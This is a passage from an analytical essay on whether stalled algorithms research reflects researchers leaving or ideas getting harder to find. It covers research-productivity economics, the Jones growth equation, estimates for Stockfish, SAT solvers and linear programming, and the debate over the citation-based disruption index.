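3. Suppose that the most talented people moved to software and other "hotter" fields, so that the typical semiconductor researcher fell from the 99.75th percentile of ability to the 99.25th. Guzey and colleagues estimate that each person would then produce a quarter as many ideas, which removes the increase entirely.
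4. Suppose that the companies became older and more bureaucratic, which made producing ideas twice as hard. The effective number of researchers is then half of what it was in the 1970s.

Only the first adjustment rests on data about what the companies researched. The estimate for talent is extrapolated from studies of mathematically gifted young people, in which those in the top 0.25% were about six times as likely to get a patent as those just inside the top 1%. Guzey and colleagues call the exercise hypothetical and find it implausible that the number of researchers needed stayed constant. Bloom and co-authors replied by asking whether anyone believes that the worldwide number of researchers on Moore's Law, at constant quality, was the same in 1975 and 2005.

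The exercise is also one-sided, because every adjustment reduces the growth in effort. Better equipment and discoveries in neighbouring fields, which Erdil and colleagues list among the commonly missed inputs, would increase it. The adjustment for bureaucracy has a more basic problem, since it counts lower output per researcher as less research. Under that definition, any fall in productivity could count as a fall in effort, so no evidence could support the exhaustion explanation. Slow companies may well cause stalls, but their slowness should be measured separately from the amount of research.

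Guzey and colleagues also object to how Bloom and co-authors measure ideas. The measure equates a steady flow of ideas with steady percentage growth for chips and with a steady number of added years for life expectancy. Measured output therefore hardly changes in either case, and any trend in research productivity comes from the count of researchers. If each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, the same data would show productivity rising about 64,000-fold. Bloom and co-authors accept that ideas have no natural unit, and say that their question is whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. The blog Nintil defends their result by claiming that it holds for any measure of research and development.

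Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, accept that the number of researchers grew but object to dividing a year's progress by the number of researchers in the same year. In agriculture, research adds to a stock of knowledge that raises productivity over many later years and gradually loses its value. If algorithms research has a similar delay, a field could lose half its researchers in 1990 and not slow down until 2000. Comparing researcher numbers with progress in the same year would not show the connection.

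### Adjusting for the quality of researchers

Bloom and co-authors argue that measuring research by spending already accounts for changes in talent, because less able researchers earn less and so add less to the total. Guzey and colleagues reply that pay varies much less than ability. For example, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak said he could design computers with half as many chips as those on sale, but as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard in 1976 he earned $25,000 a year, only 1.22 times the average for men with a four-year degree. If he had left for another field, the spending figures would barely have changed.

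Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate how the average ability of American researchers has changed. They start with people who switch between research and other jobs, assuming that these people were close to choosing differently. In one US survey, people who left science and engineering jobs earned about 15% less than those who stayed, and people who moved into such jobs earned about 22% more than those who stayed outside. Ekerdt and Wu conclude that the marginal researcher, who only just chose research, is less able than the average one.

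As the research workforce grows, it takes in more marginal researchers, so its average ability falls. The share of Americans who work in research has tripled since the 1960s, and Ekerdt and Wu estimate that average ability fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. In a later version of the paper (2026), they estimate a fall of 52.6% between 1960 and 2021. They attribute the decline mainly to the growth of college education, which brought in less able graduates.

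The adjustment is large, but it doesn't cancel the growth in numbers. If the share of people in research triples and their average ability falls by 49%, the total still grows by about half, because each newcomer adds something, even if it is less than the average. For total effort to fall while the head count rises, able people also have to leave. Suppose 100 researchers each produce one unit of work, and 100 newcomers produce 0.4 units each. Total output rises to 140 units. If 60 of the original researchers also leave, the field has 140 people, up from 100, but its output falls to 80 units.

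Ekerdt and Wu's estimates cover American research as a whole, so they can't show whether this happened in a particular field. To cancel the growth in SAT authors between 1997 and 2018, the average contribution per author would have had to fall by about 83%, far more than the fall they estimate for all researchers over six decades. The average could have fallen that much in a field that lost most of its specialists and gained many occasional users, which is another reason to count repeat authors separately.

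Less able researchers are also hard to distinguish from harder research. Ekerdt and Wu found that inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s got about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after allowing for the year of the patent. They point out that the newer inventors may have less useful experience because newcomers to an advanced field have more to learn before they can contribute, in which case the fall would reflect rising difficulty. Test scores avoid this problem because they don't depend on how difficult research has become. The scores of Americans who became scientists and engineers shifted downwards between a group surveyed from 1979 and one surveyed from 1997, while the scores of other workers did not.

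### Have researchers left classical algorithms?

Machine learning has grown much faster than older areas of computer science. According to a tally by Moclaw, yearly submissions to the main AI categories of arXiv, a server for research papers, rose from 17,635 in 2018 to 114,888 in 2025. These figures are rough because the tally is inconsistent about whether it covers three categories or four.

Growth on this scale reduces every other field's share, even if nobody leaves. A field that produced 2,000 papers in both years would have dropped from about 10% of the combined total to under 2%. The attention explanation requires an absolute fall in effort, so rising difficulty better explains a slowdown in a field of constant size, unless its best people left and weaker ones replaced them. A falling share makes such replacement more likely, because able students have more attractive alternatives,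 but it doesn't show that it happened.

In the OpenAlex data, SAT and linear programming gained authors, but their share fell because reinforcement learning and computer vision grew far faster. The data cover only these two older fields and end in 2018 for both, so they leave out the years in which AI research grew most. Neither Erdil and colleagues nor Sherry and Thompson count everyone who works on classical algorithms, so their studies can't show whether that number has fallen.

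Evidence on researchers moving to technology companies is also thin. Guzey and colleagues report that 3,002 Harvard and MIT alumni had worked at Google, more than at any other employer. This shows where talented people worked, but not what they would have researched otherwise. Any departures after 2018 came too late to explain why so few algorithm families improved in the 2010s, though earlier ones could have contributed.

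A better series would start with arXiv's official tables in *Submissions by Category since 2022* and extend them back with older yearly counts. arXiv has a category for data structures and algorithms, but authors can list a paper under several categories, and the boundary with computational complexity is blurred. The count should therefore separate papers whose main category is algorithms from those that list it only as an additional one.

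Tracking individual researchers would be even more informative. Someone who published regularly on algorithms until 2019 and has since written only about language models has probably left the field. Someone who stopped publishing after joining a company is harder to classify, because they may still be designing algorithms that their employer keeps secret.

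## Dividing a slowdown between lost effort and rising difficulty

Suppose a field lost half its authors while its progress slowed to a sixth of the old rate. The departures probably caused some of the slowdown, but how much depends on how strongly progress responds to effort and how much harder improvements have become. Economists have a short equation that connects these quantities. They originally developed it to explain why research effort kept growing for decades while progress did not speed up.

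### Research productivity in the wider economy

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimates research productivity for the US economy, computer chips, crops, medicine and individual companies. In most cases it measures progress as percentage growth, so research productivity is constant if a fixed number of researchers can maintain a fixed growth rate.

Research productivity fell in almost every case. For chips, the 18-fold rise in research effort only kept growth steady at about 35% a year. For the economy as a whole, Bloom and co-authors estimated in a 2017 working paper that research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen 41-fold. Economic growth slowed by less than half, so most of the fall in productivity reflects the increase in research effort.

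In a few cases, research productivity rose instead of falling. For cotton, it rose by 1.3% a year between 1969 and 2009, by one way of counting research. In some areas of cancer research, it rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s and then fell, so a field can get easier for a while before it gets harder.

These results support rising difficulty, but adding researchers can lower research productivity even if the remaining ideas are as easy to find as before, because two teams may unknowingly work on the same idea. If difficulty stays constant but duplicated work means that doubling the number of researchers raises progress by only 41%, progress per researcher falls by about 29%.

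Bloom and co-authors assume that doubling the effort doubles the progress. They argue that researchers duplicate each other less when a field grows gradually, and that economists have not agreed on a better assumption. They also point out that research productivity would still decline if the growth rate of effort were cut in half, a correction they call extreme. The 18-fold increase in effort on chips would become about 4-fold, so each doubling of chip density would still have become about four times as hard.

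### Challenges from 2025 and 2026

In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) ask why companies' spending on research has grown. If research productivity inside companies were falling by 8–10% a year, as Bloom and co-authors estimate, managers should have noticed and cut their research budgets. Using US Census data on manufacturers from 1976 to 2018, Ando and colleagues estimated how much a company's output rises with its stock of past research, and found that the return on additional research has doubled since the 1970s. This held whether they assumed that research loses 10% or 30% of its value each year.

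One explanation for the economy's flat growth is that companies find more useful ideas than before, but rivals replace those ideas sooner. VisiCalc, a spreadsheet program from 1979, soon had more than 18 rivals, and a Lotus program took the lead after 1983.

Faster obsolescence can reduce a company's income from research, but it can't explain a stall in algorithms. When a faster algorithm replaces an older one, the older one may lose all its commercial value, but the best known running time has improved. The study is therefore good evidence about the rewards of corporate research but only weak evidence about how hard algorithms are to improve.

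In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) object that Bloom and co-authors infer the number of ideas from economic growth instead of counting ideas. They study how research produces ideas separately from how ideas produce growth, and use patents to count the ideas. Between 1977 and 2017, patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose across all US companies but fell among publicly traded companies, the sample many earlier studies used.

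Patents also became more responsive to research spending. In the late 1970s, a company that raised its research budget by 10% typically got about 2.5% more patents, and by 2016 it got about 4.7% more. Companies whose patents grew faster had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link did not weaken. Fort and colleagues conclude that other influences held back economic growth. They suggest, for example, that companies may now benefit less from each other's ideas.

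Fort and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are not causal and that patents cover only some ideas. Ideas that companies don't patent could be the ones getting harder to find. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) counts at least five measures of research productivity in the literature and notes that they do not move together.

The dispute matters less for algorithms than for the economy. Economic growth depends on regulation, competition and much else besides ideas, while the best known running time of an algorithm depends only on what researchers have discovered, so we can measure progress in algorithms directly. But neither side's average for the economy can show whether a particular field has become harder, so the calculation has to use that field's own data.

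### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995:

**growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ**

- **A** is performance. For an algorithm, it can be the factor by which the computing needed for a task has fallen, so A = 20 means that the task now needs a twentieth of the original computing.
- **I** is research effort, such as the number of authors or experiments.
- **λ** (lambda) is the strength of the response to effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.392, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by 31%. If λ is 0, effort makes no difference.
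- **β** (beta) is the speed at which progress gets harder. If β is 0, improvements stay equally hard. If β is 0.476, each doubling of performance cuts the growth rate by 28%, provided that effort stays the same.
- **θ** (theta) is a constant that sets the overall rate. It covers whatever makes one field easier than another throughout its history, and it cancels out when the same field is compared at two dates.

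In this model, a field's progress can slow a great deal even if no researchers leave. Suppose that performance starts out growing at 30% a year, β is 0.476, and effort stays constant. The growth rate falls to about 12% after ten years and about 8% after twenty. By year twenty, performance has risen 17-fold, and every further improvement starts from that higher level.

Steady growth therefore requires growing effort. The returns to research effort, r = λ/β, determine how much effort must grow each time performance doubles. When λ is 0.392 and β is 0.476, r is about 0.82 and effort must grow 2.3-fold. When r is 5, effort must grow by only 15%.

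β is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate of progress, so productivity can fall quickly even when β is low. Bloom and co-authors calculate a β of 0.2 for the chip industry, where productivity fell by about 7% a year while transistor density grew by 35%. This is the lowest value among their cases with falling productivity. For the whole economy, productivity fell by about 5% a year while performance grew by only about 1.5%, which gives a β above 3. Chip research got harder quickly because the technology advanced so quickly, even though each unit of progress added little difficulty.

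The equation sets no hard limit on performance, which keeps rising as long as somebody keeps working, even if ever more slowly. It can therefore represent rising difficulty but not a finished field like comparison sorting. If it were fitted to such a field, the missing progress would show up as a very high β or an unexplained residual. The equation also fits technique exhaustion badly, because progress can stop abruptly when a method runs out and then jump when somebody finds another.

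The result also depends on the unit of performance, as it did for transistors. In an OECD example, American corn yields rose by a steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year between 1980 and 2008, while research effort stayed roughly constant. Yields grew from about 100 bushels to about 150, so the annual growth rate fell from 1.5% to 1.0%. Corn therefore became harder to improve in percentage terms but not in bushels. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) observes that progress that is slowing by one measure is always accelerating by some other.

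For algorithms, A also depends on input size. The analyst should choose the unit and the input size before fitting the equation, then check whether another reasonable choice changes the answer.

### Splitting an invented slowdown

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in the equation into addition. For the same field at two dates, this gives:

**change in ln(growth rate) = λ × (change in ln I) − β × (change in ln A) + residual**

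The λ term is the contribution of effort, and the β term is the contribution of difficulty. The residual is what the two terms don't explain.

In an invented field, growth falls from 30% to 5% a year while the number of authors halves and performance rises 20-fold over the same period. The change to be explained is ln(5/30), or −1.79. The change in ln I is ln(1/2), or −0.69, and the change in ln A is ln 20, or 3.00. The table splits the slowdown using two pairs of parameters. The left pair comes from the chess engine Stockfish, and the right pair is from Bloom and co-authors' work on chips, where they assume that λ is 1.

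| Contribution | λ = 0.392, β = 0.476 | λ = 1, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost effort | −0.27 | −0.69 |
| Rising difficulty | −1.43 | −0.60 |
| Residual | −0.09 | −0.50 |
| Total | −1.79 | −1.79 |

With the Stockfish values, rising difficulty accounts for 80% of the slowdown and lost effort for 15%. With the chip values, lost effort accounts for 39% and rising difficulty for 33%, leaving more than a quarter of the slowdown unexplained. Both columns use the same history of the field, so the difference comes entirely from the parameters.

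If the lost authors came back, growth would rise from 5% a year to 6.6% using the Stockfish values, or to 10% using the values for chips. A funder might pay for the larger increase but not the smaller one.

In this example, ln A rose 4.3 times as much as ln I fell, so lost effort contributed more to the slowdown than rising difficulty if r is above 4.3, and less if r is below it. For any field, this threshold is the rise in ln A divided by the fall in ln I. If performance had doubled while the number of authors halved, the threshold would be 1. Lost attention is therefore a more plausible explanation for a slowdown in a field that lost many people and advanced little than in one that had already improved for a long time.

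The residual from this split can contain luck, a change in the average ability of researchers, cheaper computing, ideas from another field, or errors in the count of effort. It is therefore not evidence for either lost effort or rising difficulty.

Lost effort and rising difficulty are also not fully independent. If the departed authors had stayed, they would have pushed performance above its 20-fold gain, making the next improvement harder to find. The gain from keeping them would therefore have been smaller than the jump from 5% to 6.6% or 10%, which assumes they return to a field at its present level.

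### Estimates for Stockfish, SAT and linear programming

The Stockfish values come from Erdil and colleagues, who combined the daily test counts with 255 measurements of the engine's performance. They converted playing strength into computing efficiency at a fixed rate of about 99 rating points per doubling of speed. Their best estimates are 0.392 for λ (standard error 0.079) and 0.476 for β (standard error 0.066). They put r at 0.825.

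The fixed conversion rate affects the estimate of β. If doubling the speed of a very strong engine now adds fewer rating points than it did in 2013, the fixed rate understates recent progress and so overstates how much harder chess engines have become to improve.

A simpler way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of performance by the growth rate of effort. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, which gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value of 0.825. The shortcut is reliable if both quantities have been growing at steady rates, because the effects of effort and difficulty then balance. It can fail when a field is still benefiting from relatively easy early gains. At the fitted r, test growth of 23% a year can sustain performance growth of only about 19% a year, far below Stockfish's 55%. If the fitted values are right, progress will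 slow even if volunteers keep adding tests at the same rate.

For SAT solvers and linear programming, Erdil and colleagues had only one long-run growth rate of performance per field. They combined it with the growth in the number of authors and with deliberately vague starting assumptions, which allowed r to lie almost anywhere between 0.03 and 37.

| Field | r from dividing growth rates | r from fitting the equation | Uncertainty |
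|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 2.4 | 0.825 | Standard error 0.15 |
| SAT solvers | 4.17 | 3.5 | 90% interval 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1.51 | 1.1 | 90% interval 0.2–3.1 |

If the estimates are taken at face value, extra effort produces much more progress in SAT than in linear programming. In the invented field, where the threshold is 4.3, rising difficulty would be the larger cause of the slowdown for every value in the linear programming interval. The SAT interval includes values on both sides of the threshold, so either lost effort or rising difficulty could be the larger cause.

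But the intervals are only as reliable as the model, and one data point can't test it. The equation has three unknowns, λ, β and θ, and finding them would take performance measurements on at least four dates, even without random variation. A single average over twenty years can't show whether progress slowed during that time. The rest of the information has to come from the starting assumptions, and Erdil and colleagues warn that one of them, about the expected pace of early progress, considerably affects the result.

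The SAT data point is partly an assumption. Erdil and colleagues based it on a comparison of old and new solvers in which better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware. They assumed that hardware speed doubled every two years and used the same rate for algorithms. If algorithms improved faster than hardware, or if hardware speed doubled more slowly, the estimate of r would change.

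The number of authors grew in both fields, so the data also contain no example of what happens when researchers leave. Using these estimates for a field that lost half its people assumes that removing researchers has the same effect as adding them, in reverse. That may be wrong, because newcomers may mostly duplicate existing work, while departing specialists may take away skills that nobody else has.

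A better data set would combine counts of repeat authors with performance figures for every year or two. Old solver versions often still run, so somebody could reconstruct some of the performance figures even for the 1990s.

### When effort and performance rise together

More data would not always help. In many fields, effort and performance both grow at fairly steady rates, which makes the effects of λ and β impossible to tell apart, a problem statisticians call collinearity.

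Suppose a field's effort grows at a steady 5% a year and its performance at a steady 10%. The equation fits this history exactly if λ is 1 and β is 0.5, because the benefit of more researchers cancels the growing difficulty. It fits equally well if λ is 0.2 and β is 0.1, or if both are 0. But if half the researchers left, the growth rate would fall by 50% in the first case, by 13% in the second, and not at all in the third. More years of the same steady growth would not help to choose between these cases.

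The US productivity data that Bloom and co-authors used are close to this extreme. The correlation between performance and effort is 0.974, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Multiplying the number of data points by 1 minus the square of the correlation gives roughly the number of unrelated observations that would be as useful for separating λ from β. For the 67 yearly figures from 1948 to 2014, this is 67 × (1 − 0.974²), or about 3.

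Erdil and colleagues estimated λ at 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82, and β at 5.42, with a standard error of 2.51. When they repeated the estimate on 100 resampled versions of the data, λ was negative in six, which would mean that more research slows progress. The ratio r was much more stable, with a median of 0.25 and a standard error of 0.056 after they excluded the negative cases.

Collinear data can therefore still show which contribution was larger, since that depends only on r, but not how much of the slowdown either one explains. In the invented field, an r of 0.82 makes difficulty the larger contribution whatever the size of λ. But if λ and β were both a tenth of the Stockfish values, effort and difficulty together would account for only about 9% of the slowdown, and the cause of the rest would be unknown. If effort has no effect at all, the ratio has no useful meaning.

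Separating the two effects requires a period when effort and performance did not move together. They were much less closely linked for Stockfish, where the number of tests rose and fell while the engine kept improving, so both estimates have small standard errors. A stalled field could be even more informative, because its number of researchers may fall while its best known performance cannot. However, we would also need to work out why the researchers left.

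### When effort responds to results

The equation treats effort as a cause of progress, but effort is often endogenous, meaning that it also responds to a field's progress and prospects. The equation already allows for one kind of feedback, because β covers difficulty that grows with performance. Its estimates become biased when a field's prospects change in ways the performance record doesn't capture, such as when researchers discover that a favourite technique leads nowhere.

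If researchers leave a field because progress has slowed, fitting the equation can attribute the whole slowdown to departures that caused none of it. Suppose effort has no effect on growth, so the true λ is 0. A technique runs out, growth falls from 30% to 10% a year, and half the authors then notice and leave. Performance barely changes during this time, so β can't account for the slowdown. Someone who fits the equation will see that growth fell by a factor of three and effort by a factor of two, and will estimate λ at about 1.6.

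The bias can also go the other way. Bloom and co-authors note that chip researchers often treat the two-year doubling of transistor density as a target. To meet a target, companies have to spend more when progress becomes harder. Suppose a new physical obstacle halves what each researcher achieves, and the industry responds by doubling the number of researchers. Growth stays the same while effort doubles, so effort seems to have no effect, even though growth would have halved without the added researchers.

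The Stockfish estimate could be biased in either direction, since volunteers may donate more computer time after good results or after the engine has fallen behind a rival. Erdil and colleagues did not correct for this and warn that it could overturn their finding that effort matters. The p-value of 0.004 does not rule out that results influenced donations, because it measures only how unlikely the pattern would be by chance.

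The standard remedy is an instrument, a variable that affects progress only by changing effort. A change in electricity prices might qualify for Stockfish if it led volunteers to switch off their computers without affecting the quality of contributors' ideas. Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrument but found none that had enough data and was clearly more believable than assuming that effort was independent. A natural experiment, in which an outside event changes effort, can provide an instrument.

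Using last year's effort to predict this year's progress rules out this year's results as a cause of that effort, but researchers may have decided how much effort to make last year based on the progress they expected this year.

### Whether researchers left before results slowed

Comparing dates may not show whether lost effort caused a slowdown. Departures that follow a slowdown look like a reaction to it, but earlier departures may be a reaction too, because researchers who expect a slowdown may leave before it shows in the results.

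Suppose that in 1990 the leading specialists in a field try the last approaches they believe in and find that none of them works. They rarely publish such failures, but they stop recommending the topic to their students. The number of authors starts to fall in 1993. Papers based on earlier ideas keep appearing until 1997, when results start to slow down. Authors start leaving four years before the slowdown, as we would expect if lost attention had caused it, but a shortage of ideas caused both.

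The opposite order can also mislead. Suppose a technology company hires away the three people responsible for most of a field's recent progress. Results slow almost at once, but the yearly count of authors barely changes, because 57 of the 60 remain. The count falls clearly only some years later, when the students those three would have trained don't join the field. The records then show the slowdown before the drop in authors, even though the loss of researchers caused it.

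The dates are also uncertain in fields that rarely improve, because nobody can say in which year they slowed down. Dates are more useful for solvers and chess engines, because developers measure them often.

Letters, grant reviews and interviews may improve the test by showing why specialists left. Someone who wrote in 1992 that every known method had failed probably left because of the field's prospects. If someone still listed promising problems but left for a much higher salary, their departure is better evidence of lost attention. Accounts from the time are more reliable than later memories, because people who know that a field stalled may remember having seen it coming.

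The order of events is most informative when researchers left for reasons unrelated to the state of the field. If a university closes a research group because of a budget crisis and progress slows several years later, the researchers probably did not leave because they expected the slowdown.

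## What citation and publication records can show

Even if nobody recorded why specialists left a field, its papers may hold some clues. Publication databases show who joined, what they cited and what kinds of results they produced. The table lists six signals to look for in a field that has slowed.

| Signal | Attention explanation predicts | Exhaustion explanation predicts | What else could produce it |
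|---|---|---|---|
| Share of first-time authors | A fall | A fall | Fewer university jobs |
| Where leavers publish next | A booming field that also draws people from healthy fields | Nearby fields where their methods still work | Retirement, or employers that keep research secret |
| Age of cited work | A rise | A rise | Older authors |
| Share of papers proving that a technique cannot go further | Little change | A rise, if a technique is exhausted | New tools that make such proofs easier |
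| Number of partial results | A fall in line with the number of authors | Fewer results per author, or smaller gains | Authors splitting their work into more papers |
| Old results finding new users | Outsiders use them to set new records | Later papers cite them mainly as background | A discovery elsewhere that makes an old result useful |

The share of first-time authors does little to distinguish lost attention from exhausted ideas, because students avoid a field without ideas as well as one without jobs. The share can also stay at 20% while a field shrinks from 100 authors with 20 newcomers to 50 authors with 10.

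A shortage of newcomers could cause a slowdown as well as follow one. Hindustan Times' *Why science is becoming less innovative* describes a study of 12.5 million scientists, who became less likely to overturn established ideas as they aged. But 王's (2026) *资深科学家的颠覆性成果“更长久”* reports that, among about 206,000 researchers with careers of over forty years, the chance of writing a highly disruptive paper fell with experience, while the chance of writing one that later work did not displace rose from about 1% to 2.2%. Author lists also can't show whose idea a paper contains, since a young researcher may invite a senior colleague to be a co-author.

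Where researchers publish after leaving a stalled field can be more informative than whether they left before or after the slowdown. If a booming field attracted them with money, it should also have attracted people from neighbouring fields that were still making progress. If only the stalled field lost people, its ideas may have run out, though a local funding cut would produce the same pattern. Moves to companies are harder to interpret. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of 143,000 AI researchers, which found that papers by those who had moved to industry were less cited and less disruptive. Their research may have become weaker, or their employers may have published only part of it.

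The age of cited work rises under both explanations, because a slow field offers few recent results to cite. It also rises as authors get older. According to Dagens PS's *Studie*, the papers that medical researchers cited were 7.9 years old on average early in their careers and 10.1 years old after forty years. After the United States ended mandatory retirement for academics in 1994, the work its scholars cited became older relative to the work British scholars cited. A change in retirement rules can therefore affect the age of cited work without any change in the supply of ideas.

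A barrier result, which proves that a technique cannot get past a certain level, is the best published evidence that the technique is exhausted. It shows nothing about other techniques, and a new approach to matrix multiplication has already passed the laser method's barrier of 2.3078.

The distance between the record and the barrier is more useful than the number of barrier papers. For the travelling salesman problem's tradeoff between time and memory, the record of 3.1861 is within 0.005 of the barrier, so the technique can barely improve it further. For matrix multiplication, the barrier still allowed an improvement of about 0.06, but refinements of the laser method gained only about 0.004 in three decades, so the technique had become very hard to improve well before its proven limit. Barrier results also take skilled work, so a neglected field may have few of them even if its main technique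 is exhausted.

Partial results include improvements to special cases and related measures, such as faster algorithms for travelling salesman problems on restricted networks. Their number should be compared with the number of authors. Suppose a field goes from 60 authors and 12 partial results a year to 30 authors and 6 results. If researchers often duplicate each other's work, those who remain should produce more per person. With the λ of 0.392 estimated for Stockfish, 30 authors should still produce about 9 results. The shortfall of 3 would suggest that the problems became harder or that the best people left, even though the unchanged output per author seems to fit lost attention. The size of each gain matters too, since authors can keep the count steady by publishing smaller improvements.

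New uses for old results can show that a field still had undiscovered ideas. Bhattacharya and Packalen give an example. In 1967 biologists isolated a bacterium that survives great heat from a Yellowstone hot spring, and in 1976 others isolated the enzyme it uses to copy DNA. Few scientists cited either finding. In the 1980s, biochemists developed PCR, a way to copy DNA by repeatedly heating and cooling it. Heat destroyed the enzyme they were using, so they had to keep adding more until they learned about the one from the hot-spring bacterium.

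The old result had no such use before PCR existed, however, so it was not simply neglected. Similarly, the lemma behind the recent progress in matrix multiplication applied to an object that Strassen had studied in 1987. This signal usually appears only after somebody has succeeded, so its absence is weak evidence that no useful old results remain. New users also count only if they improve the algorithm rather than just apply it.

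### The disruption index

The best-known attempt to detect a slowdown from citations uses the consolidation-disruption index, or CD index. It rests on the idea that a paper that makes earlier work obsolete will be cited without that earlier work. The index counts papers from the years after publication, usually five:

**CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)**

- **F** is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references.
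- **B** is the number that cite both the new paper and at least one of its references.
- **R** is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the new paper.

Suppose a new paper cites two older ones. Over the next five years, three papers cite only the new paper, one cites it together with an older paper, and two cite only the older papers. The index is (3 − 1) / (3 + 1 + 2), or 0.33. It ranges from −1, when every later paper counted cites the new paper together with at least one of its references, to 1, when every one cites the new paper and none of its references.

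In *The decline of disruptive science and technology*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2021) calculated the index for 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.5 million patents from 1976 to 2010. *Nature* published the study in 2023. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scored 0.62, while a Nobel-winning paper that built on established theorems to calculate the structure of electrons scored −0.22. The average fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. Common verbs in paper titles also changed, from ones such as "produce" and "determine" to ones such as "improve" and "use".

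Park and colleagues argue that easy discoveries running out can't explain the decline, because different fields are unlikely to use up theirs at similar rates. But a change in how all scientists cite, or in how databases record citations, would also produce similar declines across fields.

They also found that the number of highly disruptive papers stayed nearly constant while the total number of papers grew enormously. They take this as a hopeful sign that science has not reached its end. But rising difficulty would produce the same pattern, because each breakthrough would take more research. So even if the decline is real, it can't show which explanation is right.

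### Whether the decline is real

One objection to the index is that it tends to fall as reference lists get longer. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, report that the average paper had 9 references in the 1960s and 23 in the 2000s. Longer lists are more likely to include something very popular, which increases R. In the example above, suppose the new paper had also cited a textbook, and 14 other papers cite the textbook but not the new paper. R rises from 2 to 16 and the index falls from 0.33 to 0.10, although the new paper's influence is unchanged. Petersen and colleagues also simulated citation networks, and the index stayed stable when they kept reference lists from growing.

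Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, tested a version of the index that leaves out R. In the example, this version gives 0.5 with or without the textbook. It fell over time in the real citation network but stayed flat when they randomly shuffled the citations while keeping the number each paper made and received. Longer reference lists therefore do not seem to explain the whole decline.

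Missing data raises a more damaging objection. If a database fails to record the new paper's references, B and R are both zero. All four papers that cite it then count towards F, so even an ordinary paper gets an index of 4/4, or 1, the highest possible score. As databases improve, such errors become rarer and the average index falls.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argue that this happened on a large scale. A fault in plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers with a score of 1 from a chart in the original study, although the calculations included them. Holst and colleagues found that in SciSciNet, an open database, 97% of the papers with a score of 1 had no recorded references. They checked the original documents for 100 such papers, and 93 did have references. When they removed the papers with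 a score of 1, the decline in SciSciNet disappeared. The same happened in a separate database of 1.68 million computer science papers from 1970 to 2010, so the objection is especially important for anyone judging an algorithmic field.

In their reply, Park and colleagues object to the quality of the SciSciNet sample. They estimate that 20% of the entries they could match to other databases were not research. The sample included editorials, obituaries and 456 *For Dummies* guides, which rarely cite anything. They also applied the critics' statistical correction to their original data from Web of Science, a commercial database. The index still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, close to the gap between an average paper and one that won a Nobel Prize.

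The critics' corrected figures still show a decline, but a smaller one. In SciSciNet, the estimated fall by 2011 shrinks from 0.16 to 0.04 once the calculation accounts for papers without recorded references. Both corrected declines are far smaller than the original falls of 0.36 or more in the physical and social sciences, partly because of other adjustments, such as the one for longer reference lists. The remaining decline is probably not due to chance, but its size depends heavily on the database.

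*Nature* published the critique and the reply on the same day in August 2026, according to INSEAD, Park's business school. By then the critics had softened their title, which is quoted in the title of the reply, *Reply to: Dataset Artefacts Can Partially Drive the Measured Decline in Disruption* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2026). *Meta Morsels 3* (Curry, 2026), published in October, describes the dispute as not yet fully resolved. Outsiders can't easily settle it, because Park and colleagues' licence did not allow them to publish the data on individual papers. *Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026) presents the dispute as a reason for more open methods in research on science.

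Other measures offer some support for a decline. Wu and colleagues collected 105 studies, and most found falling disruptiveness, including some that used the wording of patents or the features of cars instead of citations. Some caution is warranted because Park, Leahey and Funk are among the collection's authors, and they searched mainly for works citing any of four papers on disruption, two of which Funk had co-written. The collection includes exceptions, such as an upward trend in AI research after 2014. It also lists a later study by Petersen and co-authors that found trends between 1995 and 2015 were "at the level of noise" after statistical controls. Wu and colleagues respond that most of the decline happened before 1995.

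Even with perfect data, a high score doesn't always mean a paper replaced earlier work. *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) summarises an argument by Jens Newig and thirteen co-authors that papers can score highly because they rename old ideas or because later authors fail to cite relevant work. A good survey also scores highly if later authors cite it instead of the original papers.

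The index can also make real breakthroughs look minor. In 1974, two teams announced the same new particle and cited each other's papers. Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *Machine learning rewrites the rules for measuring scientific disruption* that these mutual citations moved the papers' scores from the top 4% to the bottom 1%, because later papers that cited both seemed to be building on older work. Simultaneous discoveries also occur in algorithms research, as with the recent results on memory use in the travelling salesman problem.

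Algorithm papers often list the previous records for a problem, so they cite a new record together with the ones it replaced. A paper whose algorithm makes all earlier ones obsolete can therefore get a low score, while a survey of the same field gets a high one.

### Too much attention to established work

A field may also slow because it produces more papers than its researchers can read. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They compared years when a subject produced few papers with years when it produced many.

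In larger fields, citations go disproportionately to papers that are already famous. When electrical engineering produced about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% received 8.6% of the citations. At 100,000 papers a year, they received 16.7%. The list of famous papers also changes less. The correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's is about 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one with 100,000.

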